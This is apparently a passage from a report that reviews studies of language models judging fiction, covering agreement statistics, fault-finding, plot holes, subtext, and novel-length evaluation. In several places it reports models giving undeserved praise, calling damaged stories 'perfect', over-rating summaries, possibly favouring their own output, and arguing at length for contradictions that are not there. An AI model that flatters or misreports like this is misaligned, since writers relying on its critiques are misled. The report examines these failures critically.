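Free-marginal kappa has the opposite weakness: it can be high even when writers mark expressions at random, if they mark few of them. Two writers who each marked a random 7% of expressions as novel would agree on about 87% of them (0.93² + 0.07²), almost always because neither had marked the expression. Their free-marginal kappa would be (0.87 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.74. For random marks on 8% of expressions, it would be 0.71. The published figures are barely higher. Converted to ordinary kappas, they are roughly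 0.15 for novelty and 0.05 for fit.

Agreement may be higher than this, because the published counts don't quite match the published rates. The counts include 722 different expressions that at least one writer called ill-fitting, but 8% of 8,618 judgments is only about 690. If the writers marked expressions more often than the rates suggest, chance explains less of their agreement. Calculating ordinary kappa from the individual judgments would settle whether agreement is higher.

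It is also unclear whether the writers marked down prose they recognised as machine-written. Saakyan and colleagues found that passages with higher scores from Pangram, the AI-text detector, were not clearly less creative. But Pangram scored every machine passage at 100%, so this test only compares human passages with one another.

### Whether models marked the same expressions

Saakyan and colleagues then gave models a passage and asked them to list its novel expressions or its ill-fitting ones. They tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. In one version the models received nearly the same instructions as the writers, and in another they also received about 15 examples of the writers' choices. The researchers also fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 60% of the data.

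With labels this rare, accuracy misleads in the same way as percentage agreement, because a model that marks nothing is right about nearly every expression. The F1 score avoids this by ignoring the expressions that both the model and the writer leave unmarked:

F1 = 2 × correct marks / (all the model's marks + all the writer's marks)

The table compares three invented judges of the same 1,000 expressions, 70 of which a writer called novel, with F1 as a percentage.

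| Judge | Expressions marked | Correct marks | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 0 | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| Marks at random | 70 | 5 | 87% | 7 |
| Has some skill | 80 | 30 | 91% | 40 |

The most useful judge has an F1 of 40, although it is less accurate than the judge that marks nothing. The best models had a similar F1 on novelty. GPT-5, given examples, scored 41.3 for novel expressions and 13.5 for ill-fitting ones, compared with 9.6 and 2.3 for random marking. The large models differed little, and the examples helped little. The fine-tuned models all did worse than the large reasoning models, so training on experts' judgments helped less here than in the pairwise tests.

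Saakyan and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at finding ill-fitting expressions than novel ones, and warn against using them to find ill-fitting ones. The scores support the warning, since most of GPT-5's list would not match the writers' marks, but they don't show that GPT-5 judges fit worse than novelty. It did about four times as well as random marking on novelty and about six times as well on fit. The writers may also have agreed less about fit, which would lower any judge's score. The published results don't include a test of one writer's marks against the others', which would show how well a person does at the same task.

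The matching rule is also generous. A model's mark counted as correct if it contained a writer's mark or fell inside one, so a model that marked long stretches would be more likely to match. The random marks were similar in length to the writers', so they don't correct for this.

### Predicting experts' choices from the marks

GPT-5's marks also gave some information about which passages experts preferred. Saakyan and colleagues used 150 pairs of passages in which an MFA-trained writer and a language model had imitated the same famous author. Three experts had chosen between the two passages in each pair. For every passage, the researchers divided the number of novel expressions GPT-5 found by the word count.

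An advantage of one standard deviation in this rate raised by 88% the odds that an expert would prefer a passage. The analysis estimated the experts' general preference for one side separately, so the result shouldn't just reflect an ability to recognise human writing. But the effect is small, as GPT-5's counts of novel and ill-fitting expressions together explained only about 4% of the variation in the experts' choices.

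It is doubtful that GPT-5's count predicts the experts' choices better than a measure of rare wording. The Creativity Index, which is based on rarity, also predicted those choices, with a 66% increase in the odds, compared with 88% for GPT-5's count. When the researchers put both measures into one analysis, neither clearly improved the prediction beyond the other. They report a p-value of 0.010 for GPT-5's count in that analysis, but this is probably a misprint for 0.10, because the confidence interval in their appendix includes zero and a related test gives 0.096.

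GPT-5's count of ill-fitting expressions had no relation to the experts' choices. But in 450 comparisons of chatbot answers, ordinary users tended to reject the answers in which GPT-5 found more of these expressions. One explanation is that GPT-5 flags expressions that general readers dislike, while experts either don't mind them or notice different problems. However, the two groups also judged different texts, which may explain the difference instead.

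### The faults that writers corrected

Writers' edits are another way to locate faults. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) collected 8,035 edits to 1,057 machine-written paragraphs, about three-quarters of them literary fiction. The paragraphs averaged 205 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote them, with instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to focus on subtext.

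To find out what kinds of fault to look for, the researchers first asked eight writers to edit 200 paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words. The writers used 50 labels, which the researchers grouped into seven classes, keeping a class only if at least four writers had raised it. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing, three of them from the first group, then made the full set of edits.

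| Class of fault | Share of edits | Example of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% | "seemed to hover" becomes "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | A long sentence about a friend getting drunk becomes several short ones |
| Needless exposition | 18% | An expressway described as "a concrete behemoth" now just "cast a long shadow" |
| Cliché | 17% | A realisation that settles "like a heavy blanket" becomes "This time, though, she was alone" |
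| Purple prose | 17% for these three | "a residue of weary resilience" becomes "She cried without relief" |
| Lack of specific detail | | A doctor's vague "fall from grace" becomes a list of the injuries he treated |
| Inconsistent tense | | "began to drift" becomes "drifted" |

Needless exposition is the category most closely related to subtext, because it includes sentences that state what a reader could infer. The writers edited each paragraph and rated it from 1 to 10. Higher-rated paragraphs needed fewer corrections for cliché and awkward phrasing than lower-rated ones, but about as many for needless exposition, so an overall score may not reflect this fault.

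Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The researchers measured agreement by precision, the share of one writer's marked text that overlaps with another's. Precision averaged 0.57, but fell to 0.23 when a match also required both writers to name the same class of fault.

All three writers objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it needless exposition. One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another replaced it with an image of numbers racing one another, and the third deleted it. Both labels are reasonable, since a familiar comparison often tells readers something they already know. Disagreeing about the label therefore matters much less than disagreeing about whether the phrase works.

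### Models looking for the same faults

Chakrabarty and colleagues showed the three models 2, 5 or 25 of the writers' edited examples, then asked them to find and label the faults. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a precision of 0.46, compared with 0.57 between writers. When the label also had to match, the best precision was 0.21, compared with 0.23 between writers. Showing the models more than five examples did not improve the results.

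The models look close to human performance on precision, but precision doesn't penalise missed faults. A model that marked only one obvious cliché could score very well. Chance overlap is also likely to be high, because the writers changed so much of the text. If each of the roughly eight edits per paragraph covered five to ten words, a model marking text at random would have a precision of about 0.20 to 0.39. The study doesn't report a random baseline, so it's hard to say how much of the 0.46 reflects skill.

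This also explains why these 2024 models seem to find faults better than GPT-5 did in the study by Saakyan and colleagues. The paragraphs in the editing study were all machine-written and full of faults, while only about 8% of judgments in the Saakyan study were "ill-fitting". The two scores measure different things, so they don't show that models have become worse at finding faults.

A ranking experiment gives a better idea of whether the models' choices were useful. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. The model chose which phrases to rewrite in half of the sets and rewrote phrases that a writer had chosen in the other half. The average ranks were about 1.5 for the writers' edits, 2.0 for the models' and 2.5 for the originals. The models' edits averaged 1.99 whether a model or a writer had chosen the phrases.

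Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble rewriting faults than finding them. A model can correctly identify a weak phrase and still replace it with another weak one. Asked to add detail to a man who "seems to embody the city's frustrations", a model gave him eyes that were "a deep well of anger and desperation". This made the description longer but no more specific. A writer working on a similar problem, in a passage about a woman whose irritation at a noise was turning to calm, added that she "wasn't the only one awake at this hour". This plain detail reveals what she is thinking.

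Chakrabarty and colleagues later trained a reward model on these edits. It gave higher scores to passages whose expressions Saakyan's writers more often judged creative and fitting, which is modest evidence that the two groups of writers value some of the same things.

### What an overall originality score leaves out

An overall score for originality combines successes and failures that may be only a sentence apart. A passage with three fresh images and three that make no sense could get the same 3 out of 5 as a competent passage with neither. An editor would cut from the first and ask for more from the second. A judge that rewards rare wording would score the first higher, and might count its three failures as successes too.

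The writers' reasons also show that a phrase's originality often depends on where it appears. One expression they judged creative, "you're the ugliest woman I've ever seen", uses common words but interrupts an innocuous description of a date. Another writer praised "the days of the week whisk by like panties" for its humour, its strong voice and its connection to the passage's theme. A judge can recognise either phrase as original only by knowing what the surrounding text has led the reader to expect.

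This may be why a model can find some original phrases but fail to rate how surprising a story is. Tutone and colleagues found no relation between their judge's surprise scores and readers' scores, while GPT-5 found novel expressions at about four times the random rate. But the studies used different models and different human standards, so the contrast doesn't prove that marking phrases works better. A fair test would have the same model and the same writers score whole passages and mark phrases in them.

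Evidence from outside fiction suggests that people may also agree more about phrases than about whole texts. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors read news articles and answers to questions. Their agreement on whether a whole text was slop (low-quality, machine-like writing) was close to chance, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11. When they marked the problems in the articles, 64 to 80% of the marked spans overlapped. Unlike kappa, the overlap isn't corrected for chance, so the real difference is probably smaller. Reasoning models could not reliably find the same problems.

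Phrase-by-phrase reading can miss originality in the idea of a story. A story in which a widow keeps paying for her dead husband's gym membership could be written entirely in plain sentences, and a reader who judged each expression separately might mark none as novel.

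## Written critiques and the reading of subtext

In the studies below, models critiquing a story usually wrote comments that were specific to it and sounded sensible. They were worse at identifying the story's main problem, and they sometimes objected to things that weren't faults. Models from 2023 also misread subtext in unpublished stories, and their ratings of interpretations of subtext were a poor guide to what the stories' writers thought.

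### Four tests of a critique

Stahl and colleagues give an example of a model's feedback on a five-sentence story. Doug and Molly find a stray dog in the park, take it home and post an advertisement to look for its owner. They never find the owner, and they keep the dog. The model objected that it was unclear why the couple would post the advertisement if they ended up keeping the dog.

An editor could ask four questions about this comment:

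- Is the fault real? It isn't, because the couple kept the dog only after failing to find its owner.
- Is it the fault that matters most? A more serious weakness is that neither Doug nor Molly has anything to lose.
- Does the text support the comment? The comment mentions the dog and the advertisement, but overlooks the sentence that explains them.
- Would the advice help? Explaining the couple's decision would only repeat what the story already says.

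The comment fails all four tests, but it is specific, since it couldn't apply to any other story. Specificity is easier to achieve than accuracy. A model classified 98% of the combined review comments by Liu and colleagues as specific to the story, but only 73% as consistent with it.

### Faults planted in very short stories

Researchers can test whether a model finds real faults by adding faults to a story themselves. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) took 326 stories averaging 62 words, some of them fables, and made three damaged versions of each. One version had two neighbouring sentences swapped, another had a sentence deleted, and the third was translated into German and back ten times, which garbled some of the wording.

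Eight models wrote feedback on all 1,304 stories. Trained readers, fluent in English but not writing experts, then assessed 1,920 pieces of this feedback, with three readers for each. The table shows average scores for five of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Suggestions are correct | Fixes the biggest problem | Specific to the story | Matches the planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
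| Bloomz 176B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

Rashkin and colleagues conclude that models give specific and mostly correct advice but often miss the biggest problem. The scoring makes this conclusion less certain, because readers could answer that they saw no big problem, and the researchers scored that answer as 0, the same as a miss. This may be one reason feedback on the undamaged stories averaged only 0.49 for fixing the biggest problem.

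Another scoring rule that helped the models counted feedback as fixing the biggest problem if any one of its suggestions would do so. A list could therefore get full marks even if the important suggestion came sixth, after five trivial ones. Across all the models, the average score was about 0.70 when the prompt requested a list, 0.54 when it requested a single sentence, and 0.44 when it stated that the story had one problem and told the model to find it. The lower figures are better evidence of whether models can identify the most important fault, because a model limited to one comment has to choose.

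The models' feedback identified garbled wording more often than missing or misplaced events. It scored 0.58 for matching the fault in the retranslated stories, but only 0.38 when sentences had been swapped and 0.37 when they had been deleted. A reader can see a garbled phrase on its own, but notices a missing event only by asking how the story got from one point to the next.

One of the damaged fables shows the difference. A lynx catches a bat and refuses to spare him, because she is the enemy of all birds. Later a different lynx, the enemy of all mice, catches him. He tells her that he is a bird and escapes "once again". The story omits how he got away from the first lynx, presumably because that was the deleted sentence. The model criticised the lynx's nature as inconsistent because it had merged the two animals into one, and it didn't notice that the first escape was missing.

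The readers also wrote feedback before seeing the model's. They were more likely than the models to find nothing wrong, and when they did find problems, they commented more on spelling, grammar and coherence. The models commented more on style and on material to add or remove. Some of the models' feedback called fables unrealistic because the animals talked. Gemini 1.5 Flash sorted the comments into these categories, and its labels matched a researcher's for 84% of a sample of 480.

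The planted faults are mechanical, and a 62-word story has little room for problems of pacing or voice. A model could pass this test and still fail to notice that a novel's ending is unearned. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Undeserved praise and needless criticism

Rashkin and colleagues told every model to reply that the text was "perfect as-is" if it found no problems. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that gave this reply at random would be right about 25% of the time. The reply was correct 24% of the time for Bloomz 7B, 29% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 52% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Combined with how often each model gave the reply, these figures imply that GPT-4 called about 40% of the undamaged stories and 20% of the damaged ones perfect. For GPT-3.5 the figures were about 50% and 41%, so a writer could learn very little from its praise.

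How often the models called a story perfect depended heavily on the prompt, so an encouraging answer may reflect the prompt more than the story. GPT-3.5 called 17% of the stories perfect when asked for a list of feedback, but 85% when asked to find the one problem in the text. The Gemma and Gemini models never called a story perfect when asked, without any examples, for one sentence on how to improve it. Across all the models, adding two examples, one of which ended in praise, doubled the share of stories called perfect from 12% to 24%.

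Some of the mistaken praise was reasonable, since removing a sentence from a simple story doesn't always spoil it. When a model called a story perfect despite a deleted sentence, the readers agreed 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the undamaged stories. The readers also often disagreed with one another about whether a story needed changes (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15).

The test detects false verdicts that a story needs no work, but it doesn't measure milder flattery, such as praise for a dull opening in a critique that goes on to criticise the ending. The readers also assessed whether praise was appropriate, but Stahl and colleagues left out this criterion when they used the readers' ratings to train a model to give constructive feedback, because it applied only to this collection of stories. The training therefore did not directly penalise undeserved praise.

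### Plot holes

Checking whether a fault is real is harder for plot holes, because it requires comparing distant parts of a story. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) studied continuity errors, in which a story contradicts something it has already established.

The researchers had a model pick a fact from the first act of a published story and rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, if a story opens with a woodcutter who lost his left hand as a boy, the rewritten version gives him both hands, and the joined version might have him clasp them in prayer at the climax. At least three people checked each altered story, and the researchers kept the 207 in which a majority found a genuine error. They added 207 unaltered stories, and the stories in the combined set averaged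 731 words.

Nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the stories and judged whether each contained an error. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reached 76%, OpenAI's o1 about 70% and GPT-4o 64%.

In a second collection of stories averaging about 2,700 words, o1 scored highest, at 61%. Ahuja and colleagues also checked whether models could point to the sentences that contradicted each other. Here o1 scored 0.53 on the longer stories, while a program that always answered "no error" would have scored 0.51. Even these stories are much shorter than a novel. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

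The students' mistakes came mostly from overlooking details, and they rarely objected to something that was consistent. The best models more often reported errors that weren't there. They treated a character's bluff or pretended kindness as a contradiction, lost track of which characters were still alive, and objected to magic in fairy tales. In one story, a character says he will not try any suit more than once and then tries on several suits, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported as an error.

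False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where half of the stories had an error. With a second model checking its answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 14% of the unaltered stories. Since its accuracy was 74%, it caught about 62% of the planted errors. If an editor had 1,000 stories of similar length and 100 of them contained an error, the model would flag 62 of those and 126 of the other 900, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. On a set of 200 fairy tales, many of them longer, it flagged 31% of the originals, though some of those may contain real inconsistencies.

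Letting the reasoning models run longer generally didn't help. Ahuja and colleagues found that the models often identified a contradiction that wasn't there and then kept generating arguments for it. The number of possible contradictions also grows quickly with a story's length. A story of 200 sentences has 19,900 pairs of sentences that might conflict, and a real contradiction may involve more than two sentences.

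Even a real contradiction may do little harm, as when the location of Dr Watson's war wound changes between Sherlock Holmes stories. Ahuja and colleagues treated harmless and damaging plot holes alike, so their test measures whether a model can find inconsistencies, but not whether it can judge which ones are worth mentioning.

### Reasons that don't refer to the story

A model can also give a verdict with little or no support from the text. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) found that models agreed only weakly with people about individual stories, and also examined the models' explanations for their ratings. Three crowd workers checked each of 100 sampled explanations by Beluga-13B, a small model based on Llama 2, for five kinds of error.

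The explanations were nearly always grammatical, and only 11% were incoherent. But 31% contained claims that weren't supported by references to the story. The model also gave no explanation for 40% of its ratings with this prompt, although the prompt asked for one.

An unsubstantiated claim such as "The characters lack depth" may be fair, but without an example the writer can't check it or tell which scene to revise. This fault was probably worst in small models. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, GPT-4's feedback scored 0.94 for being specific to the story, though specific comments can still be wrong.

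An explanation also doesn't show how a model arrived at its rating. The prompt used by Chhun and colleagues ended with the word "Rating:", so the model probably gave its number first and justified it afterward. Asking for an explanation barely changed how well the ratings matched people's. If a model gives a story 2 out of 5 and cites weak dialogue, improving the dialogue might not raise the score.

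### Authors judging readings of their own stories

To comment usefully on subtext, a critic has to work out what the story implies, which takes more than answering the TTCW's question about whether subtext is present. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do this by having writers judge model-written summaries of their own stories, including any interpretation of themes.

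Nine writers supplied 25 short stories that they had never published online. Eight had a degree in writing, and seven had published other work. Subbiah and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B to summarise each story in about 400 words. GPT-4 and Llama 2 exceeded that length by about 100 words on average, and Claude refused to summarise two stories because of their content.

Using unpublished stories matters because a model may have learned about a well-known story from reviews, interviews or study guides. It could then repeat that a narrator is lying without working it out from the story. Subbiah and colleagues checked that the text was unfamiliar by measuring its perplexity for a small version of Llama 2. The stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6, while the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in the model's training data, scored 1.3. Most studies of published fiction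 can't rule out such prior knowledge.

The authors rated each summary from 1 to 4 on four qualities. GPT-4 and Claude then rated the summaries using the same questions. The first three columns of figures show how often the authors gave the top rating, and the last two show the Pearson correlation between each model's ratings and the authors'.

| Quality | GPT-4's summaries | Claude's summaries | Llama 2's summaries | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge |
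|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the important events | 56% | 39% | 12% | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Faithful to the story | 44% | 30% | 8% | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Coherent | 60% | 59% | 32% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Analyses the themes correctly | 56% | 43% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Some of the interpretations impressed the writers, one of whom said that a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". But the top rating for analysis required only that a summary touch on some of what the writer hoped to convey. Seven of the writers also marked individual errors, and even the summaries with the top rating contained an average of 1.2 unsupported interpretations each.

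Many of the mistakes came from taking the words too literally. In one story, the narrator is on a mountain summit and says, "The cold settled into me." The author meant that the narrator died there, but in the summary, the narrator decided to stay. In another, the narrator says that a man looked nice and describes feeling warm in the cheeks. Claude missed the narrator's attraction to him.

Unreliable narrators caused similar trouble. One narrator describes himself as practical and says he wants a small, normal life. He then meets a woman he thinks is just like him, and adds that she loves travelling. GPT-4's summary described both as wanting a simple life. The only evidence for this was the narrator's opinion, which her love of travelling gives the reader a reason to doubt. All three models' summaries scored 0.15 to 0.40 points lower on average for stories with unreliable narrators, but only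 ten stories had one.

Misreadings like these would also lead to bad criticism. A model that treats this narrator as reliable might report his girlfriend's love of travel as a plot hole. Newer models made a similar mistake in the plot-hole study, when they treated a character's bluff as a continuity error.

Authors are the best judges of what their stories were meant to convey, but they may see meanings that aren't in the text and would then blame the model for missing them. Each story had only one judge, so the study can't show how often this happened. A second group of experienced readers, working only from the text, could have identified the interpretations a careful reader would reach.

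### Models judging the same interpretations

The models were also poor judges of these summaries. Claude gave the top rating for thematic analysis to 85% of the summaries, while the authors gave it to 39%. For faithfulness, the figures were 85% and 27%. This over-praise could mislead a writer, because it extends to readings that get the story wrong.

GPT-4's ratings were closer to the authors', but they don't show much ability to judge individual summaries. Llama 2's summaries were clearly the worst, so a judge could do fairly well just by recognising them. Assuming the authors' faithfulness ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1, a judge that gave every summary the average rating for the model that wrote it would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the authors, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also gave 64% of its own summaries the top rating for faithfulness, while the authors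 gave it to 44% of them, which may be self-preference.

GPT-4's judgments of faithfulness matched the authors' ratings only slightly better than a simple measure of word overlap, which requires no understanding of the story. That measure, the share of two-word phrases that a summary had in common with the story, had a correlation of 0.28 with the authors' ratings.

These results show where models available in the winter of 2023–24 went wrong. They are not an estimate of how well a 2026 model reads subtext. Repeating the study would require new unpublished stories.

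### Helping the writer and agreeing with an editor

A critique can match an editor's opinion without helping the writer. "The ending feels unearned" may be what an editor would say, but it doesn't tell the writer what to change. Stahl and colleagues provide some evidence on which of these qualities people value. They hired five people with writing or editing experience to rate 600 critiques of other people's stories from 1 to 5. A quarter of the critiques came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rest from three versions of Gemma 2, a much smaller model.

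| Model | Finds the main problem | Specific | Advice would improve the story | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Gemma 2, no extra training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2, trained on all three qualities | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma 2, trained only on useful advice | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

The raters' overall opinion of a critique correlated more strongly with their opinion of its advice (Kendall's tau 0.56) than with whether it found the main problem (0.45) or how specific it was (0.23). Training the model only to give useful advice also improved its score for finding the main problem, while training it on all three qualities at once barely changed that score. One possible reason is that advice seems more useful when it addresses something important. The raters may also have scored critiques they liked higher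 on every quality.

Agreement among the raters was modest (alpha = 0.31). Nobody revised a story, so the column on advice records a prediction that following it would help. The raters also hadn't written the stories, so they couldn't say whether a suggestion suited what the writer was trying to do. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that the most serious problem in a story depends on the author's intention, and that training on a group's shared opinion could discourage unusual styles.

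Following advice to add explanation can weaken a story's subtext. In a four-sentence story used by Rashkin and colleagues, a woman hesitates, opens a door, and screams and pushes her brother away when he leaps out at her. A model suggested explaining why she hesitated and describing how she felt afterwards, but the scream and the push already convey how she felt. Professional writers often cut this kind of exposition from machine-written paragraphs, so an editor might later remove what a writer added on the model's advice.

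A critique can also be useful when an editor would disagree with it. The model that missed the death on the summit misread the author's meaning, but its mistake might show that the line is too subtle, depending on whether human readers make the same mistake. If three careful readers all understand that the narrator has died, the author has no reason to change the line.

Some software uses critiques without showing them to a writer. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Google DeepMind team, describes a story-writing tool in which a model can produce several versions of a scene. A model prompted to act as an expert editor then lists the strengths and weaknesses of each version and chooses the best. The paper reports that this process improved the stories in its evaluations but made the tool slower. The critiques could help in this way even if a professional editor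 would have made the same choice for different reasons.

A direct test of usefulness would be to give writers critiques of their own drafts, some from a model and some from an editor, without revealing which was which. Other editors could then compare each draft with its revision, and the writers could separately judge whether the revision was closer to the story they wanted to write. A model's critiques might improve the drafts by the editors' standards while moving them further from what the writers wanted, and the ratings collected so far can't show whether that happens.

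## Novels, submissions and prizes

Most tests of model critics use texts that take minutes to read, but a novel takes hours, and a model may see only part of it or a summary. In a study of 600 novels, GPT-4o's scores only weakly followed the ratings on Goodreads, a book-review website. A small model trained on Goodreads reviews did better, but those reviews come from ordinary readers, not experts. Prize panels include experts, and three of their decisions in 2026 led to public disputes over whether a person or an AI had written the winning story.

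### What changes at book length

An effect in a novel may depend on two passages hundreds of pages apart. In chapter 2 of a hypothetical novel, the narrator, a woman called Dell, borrows a ladder from her neighbour, Mr Pruitt, and says, "I meant to take it back Tuesday, and there have been a lot of Tuesdays since." Nothing comes of this for 250 pages. In chapter 31 the river floods, and Mr Pruitt drowns because he can't climb into his loft. Dell spends thirty pages on that night, though she gave her nine-year marriage one paragraph, and she never mentions the ladder.

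A judge who read only chapter 2 might reasonably call it slow, while someone who read the whole book might think it the most important chapter, but only if they remembered the ladder at the right moment. The TTCW's question about whether a story handles time well is therefore much harder to answer for a novel than for a short story.

Having experts answer it is also expensive. At 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read, so three experts would need 2,700 hours in total to read 150 novels each. At the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues paid in 2023, those hours would cost between $86,000 and $108,000. Existing judgments, such as online ratings and prizes, are therefore tempting substitutes.

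### Six hundred novels and their Goodreads ratings

For *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025. They averaged 121,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 90,000 words. The novels came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't repeat what reviewers had written about the books.

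The human standard was each novel's average Goodreads rating, from 1 to 5. Yang and Jin also collected 340,000 written reviews and used models to sort their comments under eight headings: plot, characters, writing, themes, world-building, emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations. Plot includes pacing and endings, and writing includes style and tone, which are closest to voice.

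With more than 500 reviews per novel, the average ratings should be stable, so noise in the human scores can't explain much of the models' disagreement with them. But the ratings come from people who chose to read the book. For example, most readers of a sequel probably liked the first volume, which would raise the sequel's rating. People with strong opinions were also more likely to write reviews. About 31% of one-star ratings came with a review, compared with 17% of three-star ratings. Goodreads reviewers also don't need any training in writing or editing, so an editor might not admire a novel that they rated highly.

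Yang and Jin tried four ways of giving a novel to a model:

- In one pass, the model reads the whole text. This was possible only for books of up to 128,000 tokens.
- Chapter by chapter, the model scores each chapter after seeing a summary of the earlier ones. The novel's score is the average of its chapters' scores.
- With a running review, the model revises its comments and scores after each chapter.
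- From a summary, the model sees an outline of the plot, notes on the characters and some extracts, but not the full text.

The judges scored 150 of the novels, and the table shows Kendall's tau between each judge's scores and the Goodreads ratings. NovelCritique is the model the researchers trained on reviews, and Llama 3.1 8B is the same model before that training.

| Judge | How it read the novel | Overall | Plot | Characters | Writing |
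|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One pass, shorter books only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | Chapter by chapter | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | Running review | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | Summary | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Summary | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| NovelCritique | Summary | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Assuming no ties, GPT-4o in its best overall result ordered about 58 of every 100 pairs of novels as Goodreads users did, and NovelCritique ordered about 64. With 150 books, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.11, so GPT-4o's results don't show which way of reading works best. Yang and Jin recommend the chapter and summary methods over the running review, partly because their other models showed a similar pattern.

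The one-pass result is the most likely to be out of date, because it depends on how well a model handles a very long text. The training data for the general-purpose models in the study ended in 2023. When these models read a whole novel at once, they often produced comments that could have applied to many books.

Summaries were also much cheaper. The commercial models' scores for the same novel varied between runs, so Yang and Jin averaged five evaluations of each book. Evaluating the test novels this way with GPT-4o cost $94 using summaries, $416 chapter by chapter and $499 with a running review.

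#### No separate score for pacing

None of these figures measures agreement about pacing or prose. Goodreads users give a book one overall rating, so Yang and Jin compared every score with that rating, including the scores for plot and writing. GPT-4o's 0.05 for writing means that its scores for the prose, based on a summary and extracts, were almost unrelated to how much readers liked the book overall.

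Yang and Jin conclude that writing and world-building influence readers' ratings least, probably because most published novels are similar in these respects. But the measured influence of writing would also be low if readers cared about prose and the models judged it badly. In a rougher check that didn't rely on the models' scores, Yang and Jin averaged the ratings from reviews that mentioned each quality. Those averages correlated with the overall rating at 0.72 for writing and 0.80 for plot, a much smaller difference than their conclusion suggests. This check is also imperfect, because a review that mentions the writing usually mentions other things too.

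### How a summary loses voice and pacing

Yang and Jin's summaries are built up one chapter at a time. Their instructions limit the overall plot summary to 1,000 words, or about one word for every 90 in a typical novel. If Dell's novel has 40 chapters, that allows an average of 25 words for each. The process might go like this:

1. The model summarises chapter 2: "Dell moves in and meets her neighbour, Mr Pruitt, who lends her a ladder." The event survives, but Dell's remark about Tuesdays does not. Neither does the evasiveness that makes her voice distinctive.
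2. As later chapters arrive, the model shortens the earlier part to make room. Its instructions tell it to remove characters who are absent from the current chapter and not crucial to the story. Nothing has yet shown that Mr Pruitt is crucial, so he and his ladder disappear.
3. The model reaches chapter 31 and adds, "A flood hits the village, and Dell's neighbour drowns." Thirty pages become one short sentence. Dell's marriage, which took one paragraph, also gets a sentence, so the summary no longer shows which event the novel dwells on.
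4. The judge reads the finished summary. The death now looks like an accident unconnected to anything Dell did, and the judge might criticise the novel for failing to prepare for it.

The extracts can preserve some of Dell's voice, but they can't show whether it changes after the flood. A summary could convey some of the pacing if it recorded how many pages each event takes, but not how those pages feel to read.

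The study provides only weak evidence of how much these losses matter. GPT-4o's figure for writing was 0.10 when it read the chapters and 0.05 when it read summaries, a difference well within the margin of error. Averaged over all six general-purpose models, the figures were 0.05 and 0.04. Reading the author's own sentences therefore barely helped, perhaps because these models couldn't use the information in them.

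The other methods have different weaknesses. An average of chapter scores ignores their order, so a novel that rises from 2 to 5 scores the same as one that falls from 5 to 2. A slow chapter also lowers the average, even if it makes a later shock possible. The running review should handle this better, because the model can revise its assessment as it reads. In practice, Yang and Jin found that models tended to stick to their assessment of the early chapters, whether by continuing to praise a book when its later chapters had problems or by continuing to criticise one that had started badly. Such a judge would give too little weight to the quality of the ending.

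The models' critiques disagreed about the pacing of *Remedial Magic*, a fantasy romance about a librarian who discovers she is a witch, which had an average Goodreads rating of 2.9. GPT-4o's critique praised its "well-paced storytelling", the untrained Llama's called the pacing uneven, with some rushed sections, and NovelCritique's called it somewhat slow. Readers can disagree in the same way, but NovelCritique was given only a summary and extracts, which provide little evidence about a novel's pacing.

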